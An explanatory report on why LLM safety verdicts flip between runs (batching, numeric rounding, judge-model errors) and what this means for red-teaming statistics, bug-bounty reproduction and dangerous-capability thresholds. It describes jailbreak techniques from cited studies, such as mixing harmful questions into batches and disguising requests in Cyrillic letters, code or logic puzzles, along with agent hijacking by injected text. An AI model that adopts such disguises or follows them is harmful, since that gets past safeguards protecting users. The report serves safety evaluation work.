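In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) placed one harmful question among harmless ones in the same prompt. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 2% of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, when they came alone, and to 55% when they came with harmless questions. The average over six models rose from 0.8% to 62.2%. These increases come from changing the prompt, so they are not evidence about serving conditions.

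### Small models in batches of different sizes

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) is the most detailed study of serving conditions and combines four experiments. The first ran three instruction-tuned models, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters, at temperature zero, in batches of 1 to 32. The safety prompts covered harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and questions that test for social bias. As a control, the models answered questions on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

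Across 31,410 scored results, the automated label changed in 0.51% of safety cases and 0.14% of capability cases. A smaller repeat on a selected set of prompts gave 1.68% and 0.42%. Batching seems to affect safety more than capability, but the difference may come from answer length, since two of the three capability control sets are multiple-choice tests and short answers have fewer chances to diverge.

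Most of the changes were also scoring errors. A reviewer read 63 cases in which the label had changed and found that the model's behaviour had changed in only 17. In the others, the scoring software had made a mistake, such as failing to recognise a reworded refusal. Kadadekar reports a corrected rate of about 0.16% but doesn't give the denominator. Since 17 of all 31,410 results would be only 0.05%, the rate must refer to a smaller set of about 10,600.

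Only one person reviewed the cases, so there is no way to tell how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. The review also covered only cases the software had flagged. It could remove false flips but not find real ones the software had missed, so 0.16% is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

### Fifteen models

The second experiment had 127,224 records from 15 models. Safety labels no longer changed more often than capability labels (the ratio between the two rates was 0.94). Depending on the model, 0.00% to 2.39% of safety labels changed. The type of safety training did not detectably predict a model's rate, although 15 models are too few to rule out a link.

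How often batching changed the model's text at all was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.91 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.97). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a fixed scoring rule always gives identical text the same label. The measure is still useful, since a tester can easily count changed texts before paying anyone to judge them.

This experiment relied on automated pattern matching. If the same share of its flips were scoring errors as in the first experiment, the real flip rate for the most fragile model would be about 0.65% instead of 2.39%. That is only a rough guess, because the scoring error rate probably differs between models.

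The flips also went in different directions in different experiments:

| Experiment | Towards compliance | Towards refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Three small models | 26 | 18 |
| Fifteen models | 81 | 159 |
| Different neighbouring requests | 28 | 3 |

If each flip were equally likely to go either way, the imbalances in the second and third rows would both be very unlikely. But they point in opposite directions, so they can't both reflect a general effect of batching. The direction probably depends on the models, the prompts and the scoring method. The flips also aren't independent, because one unstable prompt can flip at several batch sizes. These counts therefore don't support the claim that batching makes models either less safe or safer.

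### Different neighbours in the batch

In the third experiment, Kadadekar tested whether it matters which other requests are in the batch. Kadadekar kept the intended batch size at 8 and compared five mixtures of neighbouring requests, with 14,250 records in all. The mixture had no detectable effect on the overall results, but the experiment could detect only a shift of 4.7 percentage points or more. That is about nine times the 0.51% flip rate in the first experiment, so an effect the size of that flip rate could easily have gone unnoticed.

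Also, Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch. The server used continuous batching, which adds new requests and removes finished ones as it runs, so the batch size could vary. That variation may have caused the 31 flips in the last row of the table, even if the content of the other requests had no effect.

For dense models, a null result is what one would expect, since the contents of the other requests made no difference in Cankaya's tests.

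### The same prompts with batch-invariant kernels

The fourth experiment tested the cause of the label changes. Kadadekar used an H100 GPU to rerun 55 cases whose labels had changed in the first experiment, once with ordinary vLLM and once with its batch-invariant kernels.

| Kernels | Cases | Changed labels | Changed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55 | 22 | 25 |
| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

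This is good evidence that the order of addition caused the flips that ordinary vLLM reproduced. Flips can also depend heavily on the exact serving stack. With ordinary kernels, 33 of the 55 cases did not flip again, and only 15 of the other 22 flipped in the original direction. The prompts that flip on one server may therefore not be the ones that flip on another.

The experiment can't show how common flips are, because Kadadekar chose cases that had already flipped. It covers three small models on one version of vLLM, and Kadadekar warns against applying any of the results to very large models.

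Kadadekar considers batching a smaller concern than compressing a model's weights, which had much larger effects in related work. Changing the inference engine may also matter more than batching, since Pape and colleagues found an 8.9-point difference between engines on a jailbreak test.

### Repeated runs of models with 7 to 12 billion parameters

Two other studies report higher flip rates, although neither was designed to measure the effect of batching. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) disguised the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, then sent them to four dense models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One disguise replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same.

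When a test was repeated at temperature zero, only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical, depending on the model and how the requests were disguised, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped. The main result, the difference in refusal rate between harmful and harmless requests, varied by only 1 to 6 percentage points over four to eight repeats per model. The disguises may have raised the flip rate by making refusals less certain. One model refused 30% of the disguised harmless requests and another refused 99%, but no model refused more than 16% of the same requests in plain text.

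The paper attributes the variation to batch composition but doesn't test this. The batch size was always 8, and Cankaya's evidence suggests that repeated runs with identical batches should have produced identical text. Perhaps the runs grouped the prompts differently. Software usually pads the prompts in a batch to the length of the longest one, so a different grouping can change the order in which numbers are added, even at a fixed batch size.

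In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 plainly harmful requests to four dense models at four temperatures. At each temperature, every model answered each request five times with different random seeds. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The seed has no effect at temperature zero, so any variation in the labels there must come from the server or the judge.

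| Model | Prompts with more than one label in five runs, temperature 0 | Same, temperature 1 | Average share of runs with the most common label, temperature 0 | Same, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 98.6% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 98.5% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 96.7% | 94.5% |

With another judge, Llama 3.1 70B, a single run of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of five runs on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the single run is one of the five that determine the majority.

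A flip rate of 5% is compatible with an agreement rate of almost 99% because the two measure different things. If four runs refuse and one complies, the prompt counts as unstable, but a run chosen at random still has an 80% chance of matching the majority. Five runs also give a label more chances to change than two do. Based on the table, if the runs split only four to one or three to two, the label changed between any given pair of temperature-zero runs for about 2% to 6% of prompts. That is close to the 1.0% to 4.3% that Zhang, Xu and colleagues found.

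Part of the gap between these figures and Kadadekar's 0.16% comes from the labels. Larsen uses a third label, partial compliance, between refusal and compliance, which gives a verdict more ways to change. Over all four temperatures, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once. This fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal. The two studies also tested different models, and no one checked Larsen's label changes by hand.

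### Separating the judge from the model

A verdict can flip because the response changed or because the judge labelled the same response differently. If two runs produce identical text but receive different verdicts, the judge must have caused the flip.

Larsen checked whether the judge gave identical responses the same label, using two of the models at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 643 of the 876 prompts, and the judge's label varied for only one of them. Qwen2.5 7B gave five identical responses to 154 prompts, and the label varied for nine, or 5.8%. The judge ran at temperature 1, which probably increased the variation.

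At least nine of the 81 flips for Qwen2.5 were therefore the judge's errors. The number could be much higher because the judge can also be inconsistent about responses that did change. If its labels varied at the same 5.8% rate on the other 722 prompts, its inconsistency would account for about 51 of the 81 flips in all. For Llama, the same calculation attributes only one or two of about 45 flips to the judge, so most of that model's flips came from changes in its responses.

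*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in hosted models with another judge, GPT-5-mini, which decided whether each response was harmful. The study tested several defences against jailbreaks, one of which does nothing unless a request includes an image. That defence's results on text-only requests were therefore in effect a second run of the undefended model. Each pair of runs used 100 prompts at temperature zero, with harmful requests disguised as incomplete computer code or as problems in formal logic.

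| Model | Disguise | Identical responses | Flipped verdicts | Shift in attack success rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Code | 100 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Logic | 100 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 57 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Logic | 54 | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Code | 45 | 28 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Logic | 47 | 15 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | Code | 0 | 14 | 2 |
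| GPT-4o mini | Logic | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Code | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 13 | 15 | 5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same 200 responses in both runs, yet ten verdicts changed, so the judge alone caused those flips. Claude's row of zeros is less informative than it looks, because Anthropic's filter returned a blank response to most of the code prompts.

For GPT-4o mini, no two responses were identical, and the paper concludes that changes in the responses caused most of the flips. That may be right, but a judge that changes 3 to 7 verdicts per 100 on identical text could account for between a fifth and half of the flips. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini as their judge, so judge error could in principle explain all of the 1.0% to 4.3% they report. Their judge had the easier task of recognizing a refusal, so its error rate was probably lower.

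Some of the hosted models may be mixtures of experts, but these results can't show that routing caused any of the flips, because outsiders don't know how the providers batched the requests or whether both runs used the same hardware and software. Over longer periods, the provider may also change the model. When Zhang, Guan and colleagues repeated 18 configurations on different days, the attack success rate differed by up to 10 points, with a median of 2.

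Testers can measure how much the judge contributes to verdict flips by saving every response and judging it twice. They can then compare the share of verdicts that change on the same text with the flip rate between runs.

### Why the average hides the flips

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28 of 100 verdicts on the code prompts changed, but the attack success rate moved by only 2 points because 15 flips went one way and 13 the other.

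If flips are independent and equally likely to go either way, the typical (root-mean-square) shift in the score between two runs is √(*F*/*n*), where *F* is the share of verdicts that flip and *n* is the number of prompts. The ten pairs of runs in the table averaged 12.3 flips per 100 prompts, which predicts a typical shift of 3.5 points. The actual shifts ranged from 0 to 7 points, and their root mean square was also 3.5, so the flips cancelled about as much as chance would predict.

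Flips in opposite directions cancel more fully as the test gets larger, so the overall score shifts less. With a flip rate of 4%, the typical shift is 2 percentage points on 100 prompts, 0.9 on 500 and 0.4 on 2,500. A larger test can therefore give a steadier score even though it contains more prompts whose verdict depends on the run.

The flip rate also doesn't show how the instability is distributed across prompts. If a model complies with a prompt in a fraction *q* of runs, the chance that two runs disagree is 2*q*(1 − *q*). A flip rate of 1% could mean that the model complies half the time on 2% of prompts and never changes on the rest. It could also mean that the model complies with every prompt about once in 200 runs. Distinguishing these cases requires running the same prompts many times, not just twice.

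Larsen's results are closer to the first case. For Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of prompts received the same label across all 20 combinations of seed and temperature. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By this standard, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Much of the instability therefore involved requests where it is debatable whether the model should refuse, but not all of it, since some hacking requests were also unstable. Most of these responses were generated at temperatures above zero, so serving conditions explain only part of the variation.

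An unstable verdict on a dangerous prompt matters even if the average score hardly changes, because a malicious user can send the request again. Suppose a model gives bomb-making instructions in 30% of runs. A single run has a 70% chance of recording a refusal, and even if it records the failure, the failure rate across 500 prompts rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

### What applies to large mixture-of-experts models

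Rounding affects both dense and mixture-of-experts models, so it is reasonable to expect some verdicts to flip in large sparse models too, unless the server uses batch-invariant kernels or the model is never close to switching between refusing and complying with a request. The finding about judge error also applies to these models, because judge error doesn't depend on the architecture of the model under test.

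The rates may differ in other models, since they ranged from zero to 2.39% even among Kadadekar's 15. A larger model may refuse harmful requests more firmly, which would lower the rate. But many recent models reason at length before they answer, which gives the text more chances to diverge before the model decides whether to refuse. Routing to a different expert could add to this divergence, but the evidence on how much comes mainly from mathematics and ordinary text.

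The results on neighbouring requests are the least transferable from dense models to mixture-of-experts models. With a capacity limit or batch-aware routing, other requests could affect a refusal in ways that no experiment on dense models would reveal.

To look for such effects, a tester could keep the batch size fixed, change only the other requests and judge each distinct response once. This would take many prompts, because even if none of 500 independent verdicts changed, the true flip rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Ruling out a rate of 0.16% would take about 1,900 independent verdicts with no flips.

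## What does the variation mean for red-teaming?

Red-teamers try to get a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse. They either produce a transcript of a failure or search without finding one, and verdicts that depend on the batch affect these two results differently. The available measurements come mostly from dense open models and hosted models of undisclosed design, but the probability calculations apply to any model.

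### One failure is enough

Suppose a tester prompts a public service at temperature zero and gets instructions for making a poison. The developer sends the same prompt and gets a refusal. If the two requests ran in different batches, both answers are genuine outputs of the system. The tester's transcript shows that the system can fail, even if the developer then gets a hundred refusals.

The finding could still be a mistake, because the judge may have mislabelled a harmless answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this risk to calculate how strong the evidence from a finding is. If a procedure wrongly reports a failure with probability ε, a finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the failure by 1/ε, or 100 if ε is 1%. Kaur is writing about reproduced findings, but when experts can read the transcript and check the instructions, a second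 occurrence adds little evidence that the first one happened.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that triggers a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs.

### What a clean search shows

If a prompt produces a harmful answer with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

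A failure with a probability of 0.2% per attempt has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts and an 86% chance in 1,000. In a million uses, it would happen about 2,000 times. If two teams each make 100 attempts, there is a 30% chance that exactly one of them finds it. The teams would then appear to disagree about the model, although they had run the same test on the same system.

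After *n* attempts without a failure, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean run 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a hundred clean attempts exclude failure rates above about 3%, and a thousand exclude rates above about 0.3%, so even a thousand could miss the 0.2% failure. Kaur calculates that a clean run on AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper limit of 0.57%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and a clean run on it gives a limit of 0.14%, or up to 1,400 failures in a million uses.

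Clean results are nevertheless good evidence about common failures. Kaur calculates that 520 clean results favour a failure rate of 0.5% over a suspected rate of 1% by about 14 to 1, but favour 0.05% over a suspected 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

Researchers have found cheaper ways to study rare failures than sending the same prompt thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, shift a model's internal activations to make a less safe version of it, and sample *k* responses from that version. They then weight each response by how likely the original model was to write it:

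$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

where *h* is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, but the method requires access to the weights.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability of a harmful answer to each of several hundred queries, partly from token probabilities, and extrapolates from the highest estimates to a larger set of queries. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

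In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI have a new model write the next response in real past conversations. According to AlgeriaTech, this method can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would happen nearly 5,000 times a day.

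### A thousand repeats can count as one

The rule of three assumes independent attempts. On a private server at temperature zero, with a fixed batch and no other source of variation, a thousand attempts at one prompt all give the same answer. If that answer is a refusal, the rule would put the failure rate below 0.3%, but the tester has learned only that the model refuses this prompt in this batch. If the model complies in batches of 12, a tester who sends requests one at a time will never find out, but some users will get that answer at busy times.

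Kaur describes a standard correction for related attempts, and applies it to prompts written from the same template. It works for batch conditions too:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation between attempts within a group. If 1,000 attempts at one prompt are split evenly among 40 batch conditions, and every attempt in a condition gives the same verdict, ρ is 1 and the effective number of attempts is 40. Finding no failures then shows only that the prompt fails in less than about 7% of such conditions. If ρ is 0.1, as might happen when sampling varies the answers, the effective number is about 294. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate and that fractional sample sizes should not be used in exact confidence intervals.

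The 40 conditions also have to resemble those in real use. If the server limits expert capacity, the content of other requests in the batch can change an answer, so testers would learn little about mixed traffic from 40 batches filled with copies of the test prompt.

Published results often leave out what readers need to make this correction. As an example, Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model that gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that drew a harmful response (1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%), but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

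### When the failure doesn't come back

A developer who receives a report of a failure usually starts by trying to reproduce it. In Kadadekar's replay on small dense models, most flips did not recur on ordinary kernels, and none did on batch-invariant ones. Batch-invariant kernels make replays repeatable, but they don't necessarily help the developer find the fault. If the model refuses on the first replay, it will refuse on every replay, even if the user saw a different answer.

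Outputs from hosted models can be just as hard to reproduce. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature zero. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experiment can't show whether routing, batching or something else caused the difference.

Some companies make reproduction a condition for accepting a report. In its safety bug bounty, OpenAI (2026) considers reports of an outsider's text hijacking a user's AI agent only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that this threshold is far too high, because a failure can do great damage even if it occurs in only one scenario.

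A threshold saves the company's staff from investigating noise, but it measures severity poorly. If a piece of text hijacks 1% of the agents that read it, and 10,000 agents visit the page, about 100 users are affected. The same report might also pass the threshold on one server and fall below it on another.

When a failure is hard to reproduce, a useless fix can look successful. Suppose the model complies with the reported prompt 0.2% of the time, and the developer patches it and then sees 100 refusals in a row. There was an 82% chance of that result even if the patch did nothing. It would take about 1,500 refusals in a row to bring that chance down to 5%.

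The reported prompt is also a bad test of the patch because it was probably close to the line between refusal and compliance, and almost any change to the model moves such prompts a little. The patched model may refuse this prompt but comply with similar ones. A better test is to run many related prompts before and after the patch, under the same range of batch conditions, and count changes in both directions. By Kaur's calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts for each version.

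### Why two teams report different success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two red teams' attack success rates are comparable only if both teams are estimating the same quantity and measuring it accurately. They liken the usual practice to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

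The number of attempts is a common source of this mistake. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, note that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. On a dense 7-billion-parameter model, they compared an attack that wraps the request in fiction with one that keeps rewording it. Rewording was ahead by 32 percentage points when it had up to 25 attempts and the fiction attack had one. It was behind by 50 points when both had at most five attempts and rewording followed one line of revisions instead of five.

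The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate even more. Across three dense models, a search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of attacks that translated the request into less common languages as successful, while a judge model counted 2.7%. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses chosen for review had merely translated the request back into English.

Readers often can't tell which model a team attacked. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences. They found that 53 did not identify the model precisely enough to reproduce the work, and none of them discussed the problem. In their own tests, two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed a secret in 4.6% and 16.1% of 1,000 attempts. The dense Llama 3.1 8B did so in 10.0% of attempts with 8-bit weights and 32.3% with 2-bit weights.

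Faults in how test software batches prompts also cause variation. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for attack research, reports that a widely used routine mishandled batches of prompts with different lengths. With Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, this routine reproduced the first 256 tokens of the single-request answer only 19% of the time, while a corrected routine did so 71% of the time. The differences were larger than rounding alone should cause. Separately, fixing errors in how the software split text into tokens raised one attack's success rate by up to 28%.

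When a team matches the original settings as closely as it can, the gaps are smaller but remain. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks. The new success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, ranging from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. The low end somewhat understates how far the rebuilt attacks fell short, because the agents got a second try whenever their result was more than 10 points below the published rate.

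Rounding differences can flip some verdicts, but they typically shift a score on 100 prompts by only about 2 points. If two teams' scores differ by 20 points, there is almost certainly another cause, and the teams should compare judges, attempt limits and model versions before attributing the gap to the server.

### When an attack has to work more than once

Most attack papers count a prompt as successful if it works once. Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting it only if all *k* checks in a row come out harmful. If prompt *i* passes each independent check with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, the expected success rate over *N* prompts is

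$$\text{ASR}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

The table shows how much the choice of rule matters for a single prompt.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10 | Ten successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | Practically 0 |
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 90% | Practically 100% | 35% |

One study tested four attack methods on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them a large mixture-of-experts model. According to the abstract, success rates fell by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt had to succeed more than once. But the detailed results show a fall of 12 to 24 points when the number of checks rose from one to ten.

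The paper's control suggests that the inconsistency came from the judge rather than from the model's compliance. When the judge ran at temperature zero, the success rate was the same for one check and for ten. If the model had written a new response for each check, some of those responses would surely have differed, so the judge seems to have scored the same text repeatedly. The fall in the success rate therefore measures the judge's inconsistency and gives little evidence of how often a working attack will work again.

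The stricter rule also measures something less important for safety. It identifies attacks that anyone can use reliably, but it gives almost no weight to a prompt that works 30% of the time, even though an attacker can send that prompt again.

### What to record with a finding

A good record lets a developer investigate a failure without having to get lucky in a replay.

| Record | What it is for |
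|---|---|
| The full transcript as tokens, including the system prompt and any text that the software adds | Sending exactly the same input, since some software inserts the current date |
| Model version, date and means of access, precision, software, hardware and sampling settings | Rebuilding the serving stack |
| Batch size, other requests and cache state, if the tester runs the server | Recreating the batch condition |
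| Attempts and failures for each prompt and condition, and the rule for stopping | Estimating the failure rate |
| Judge model, its settings and every verdict | Separating judge errors from failures |
| Token probabilities and expert choices, where available | Finding where the answers diverged |

Evertz and colleagues recommend much of what is in the second row, and Kaur much of what is in the fourth. Current practice falls well short of these recommendations. In nine safety disclosures for leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials.

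With token probabilities, a developer can feed the recorded answer back to the model one token at a time and look for where it would now choose a different token. If the only difference at temperature zero is a near-tie, with a logit gap of perhaps 0.06, ordinary rounding can explain the failed replay. If the recorded token trails by 3 logits, rounding almost certainly can't explain it, and the developer should suspect a different model version or a missing system prompt.

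If the expert choices were recorded, the developer can also force the model to use the original experts, as Ma and colleagues did in training. If the harmful token becomes the most likely token again, a change in routing probably contributed to the failure. Outside testers normally can't see expert choices, so only the provider could keep this part of the record.

### Does ordinary sampling drown out the effect?

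When a service samples at a temperature near 1, the sampling itself makes its answers vary much more than rounding does. Angell and colleagues sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five open models. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Judge errors may inflate the larger figures. If a model always refused a request, a judge that wrongly flags one response in 10,000 would still have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of the 10,000 refusals.

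Rounding has little effect on how often a model fails at temperature 1. If an answer depends on one choice between two tokens, a shift of 0.1 in the logit gap moves a failure probability of 0.2% to about 0.22%. In a million uses, that is about 2,200 failures instead of 2,000. Rounding pushes some gaps up and others down, so part of the change would cancel out across varied traffic. A red team that wants to measure this failure rate should use more samples and more prompts before it tries to control rounding differences between kernels.

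The argument that sampling randomness masks the variation from batching doesn't work at temperature zero, where there is no sampling. It also doesn't help testers reproduce a particular failure. Testers sometimes save the random seed to repeat a sampled answer exactly, but the seed fixes only the random numbers. If the batch has shifted the probabilities, the same random number can select a different token.

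Sampling also can't correct for a consistent difference between the test server and the deployed one. Suppose a server with a capacity limit or batch-aware routing fails on a certain prompt 0.2% of the time when quiet and 1% of the time when busy. A tester who draws 10,000 samples at a quiet time will see about 20 failures and report a rate between 0.12% and 0.31%. Drawing more samples at quiet times would narrow that range around 0.2% and still miss the 1% failure rate at busy times.

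## Can a pass/fail capability threshold cope with the variation?

AI developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking a well-defended network, and take extra precautions when a model reaches a threshold. Because scores vary from run to run, a model near the threshold can pass it in one run and fall short in another. Averaging several runs largely solves this if the tester sets the decision rule in advance, but it can't correct an error that affects every run in the same way. The evidence on long agent tasks comes from closed models whose designs are undisclosed, and most of the rest comes from dense open models, which don't use expert routing, so none of it shows how much expert routing contributes to the variation.

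### From score to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too.

These definitions don't contain scores. To apply them, OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The group's conclusion also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were.

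Overall judgement gives less protection against a misleadingly low score than against a misleadingly high one. If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, the committee may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If the model crosses one, the committee can ask for deeper tests, which might show that the high score was due to chance. The framework's section on measuring capabilities doesn't set a number of runs or a rule for combining their results.

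One sensible way to handle a noisy measurement is to take precautions when a developer cannot rule out that a model meets the threshold, because the precautions then don't have to wait for a precise score. OpenAI did this with its Astra model in 2026. In August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, based on test results and expert assessments. It then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also promised to revise the framework. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model did meet the threshold.

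### Splitting up the uncertainty

A score is uncertain for four reasons. The tester could have chosen other tasks, the model could have sampled other tokens, the server could have run under other conditions, and the judge could have given other verdicts. Once the tasks are fixed, only the last three make the score vary between runs.

Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the chance that the model passes task *i* in a run. If the tasks vary independently, the average score over *R* runs of *n* tasks has the variance

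$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{A}) = \frac{1}{R\,n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)$$

A task that always passes or always fails adds nothing to this sum. A task that passes half the time adds the most, 0.25.

Suppose a test has 200 tasks, and a model always passes 60, always fails 90 and passes each of the other 50 half the time, independently. Its expected score is (60 + 25)/200, or 42.5%. The variance in the number of tasks passed is 50 × 0.25 = 12.5, so the standard deviation of one run's score is √12.5/200, or about 1.8 percentage points. To reach a 45% threshold, the model has to pass at least 30 of the 50 unstable tasks, which happens in about 10% of runs.

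Repeating the test reduces the variation between runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Across different draws of 200 tasks from the same large pool, the standard deviation of a single run's score would be 3.5 points. Averaging five runs on each draw would lower it only to 3.1, and no number of runs would bring it below 3.0. Five runs are enough if the threshold applies to this model's score on these 200 tasks, but a threshold for its general hacking ability would require more tasks.

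The variance of a single task can be split further:

$$p_i(1-p_i) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_b(p_{i,b})}_{\text{serving}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_b[\mathrm{Var}_s(q_{i,b,s})]}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[q_{i,b,s}(1-q_{i,b,s})]}_{\text{judging}}$$

Here *b* is the serving condition and *s* the sampled response, *p*<sub>i,b</sub> is the chance of passing under that condition, and *q*<sub>i,b,s</sub> is the chance that the judge passes that response. Suppose one of the unstable tasks passes 60% of the time when the server is busy and 40% when it is quiet, the server is busy half the time, and the judge mislabels 5% of responses. Serving then contributes 0.01 to the variance (4%), sampling 0.1925 (77%) and judging 0.0475 (19%). At temperature zero the sampling term disappears.

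### When all the tasks move together

The 4% figure is far too low if every task in a run shares the same serving condition. If all 50 unstable tasks behave like the one above, the model's expected score is 45% on a busy server and 40% on a quiet one. The serving condition alone then gives the score a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 1.7 from sampling and judging. Serving accounts for about two thirds of the variance because its effects on different tasks add up instead of cancelling. The chance that one run reaches 45% rises from 10% to 28%.

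Published results suggest that scores on different tasks sometimes move together, though not necessarily because of the server. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran seven models up to 128 times per test at temperature 1. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, GPT-4-Turbo's score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points, and its best run was 11 points above its worst. Four of the six open models, all dense, had standard deviations between 4.08 and 4.92 points.

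Those four figures are larger than the formula allows. Since *p*(1 − *p*) can't exceed 0.25, the standard deviation for 164 independent tasks can't exceed 0.5/√164, or 3.9 points. On a set of 1,319 mathematics problems the limit is 1.4 points, but Llama-3-8B's standard deviation was 2.5. Something must have shifted many answers in the same direction within a run. Perhaps all the tasks shared a random seed, which could lead the model to begin many answers in the same style. Testers should therefore calculate the spread from the scores of whole runs where they can, instead of using the formula.

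### Fixing the rule in advance

The same model can be almost certain to pass or almost certain to fail, depending on how the tester combines the runs. The table uses the 200-task example, assuming independent tasks and an expected score of 42.5%.

| Rule for reaching the threshold | Chance that the model reaches 45% |
|---|---|
| One run | 10% |
| At least one of five runs | 41% |
| Most of five runs | 0.9% |
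| Mean of five runs | 0.1% |
| Count every task that the model passes at least once in five runs | Practically 100% |

Under the last rule, the expected score is 54.2%. If a task counted only when the model passed it on all five attempts, the expected score would be 30.8%.

Security testers already use more than one of these measures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for one set of cyberattack scenarios. For a set of 22 shorter challenges, it reports that the model solved 20 at least once. Readers can't compare the two figures directly, because the number of challenges solved at least once can rise but never fall with more attempts.

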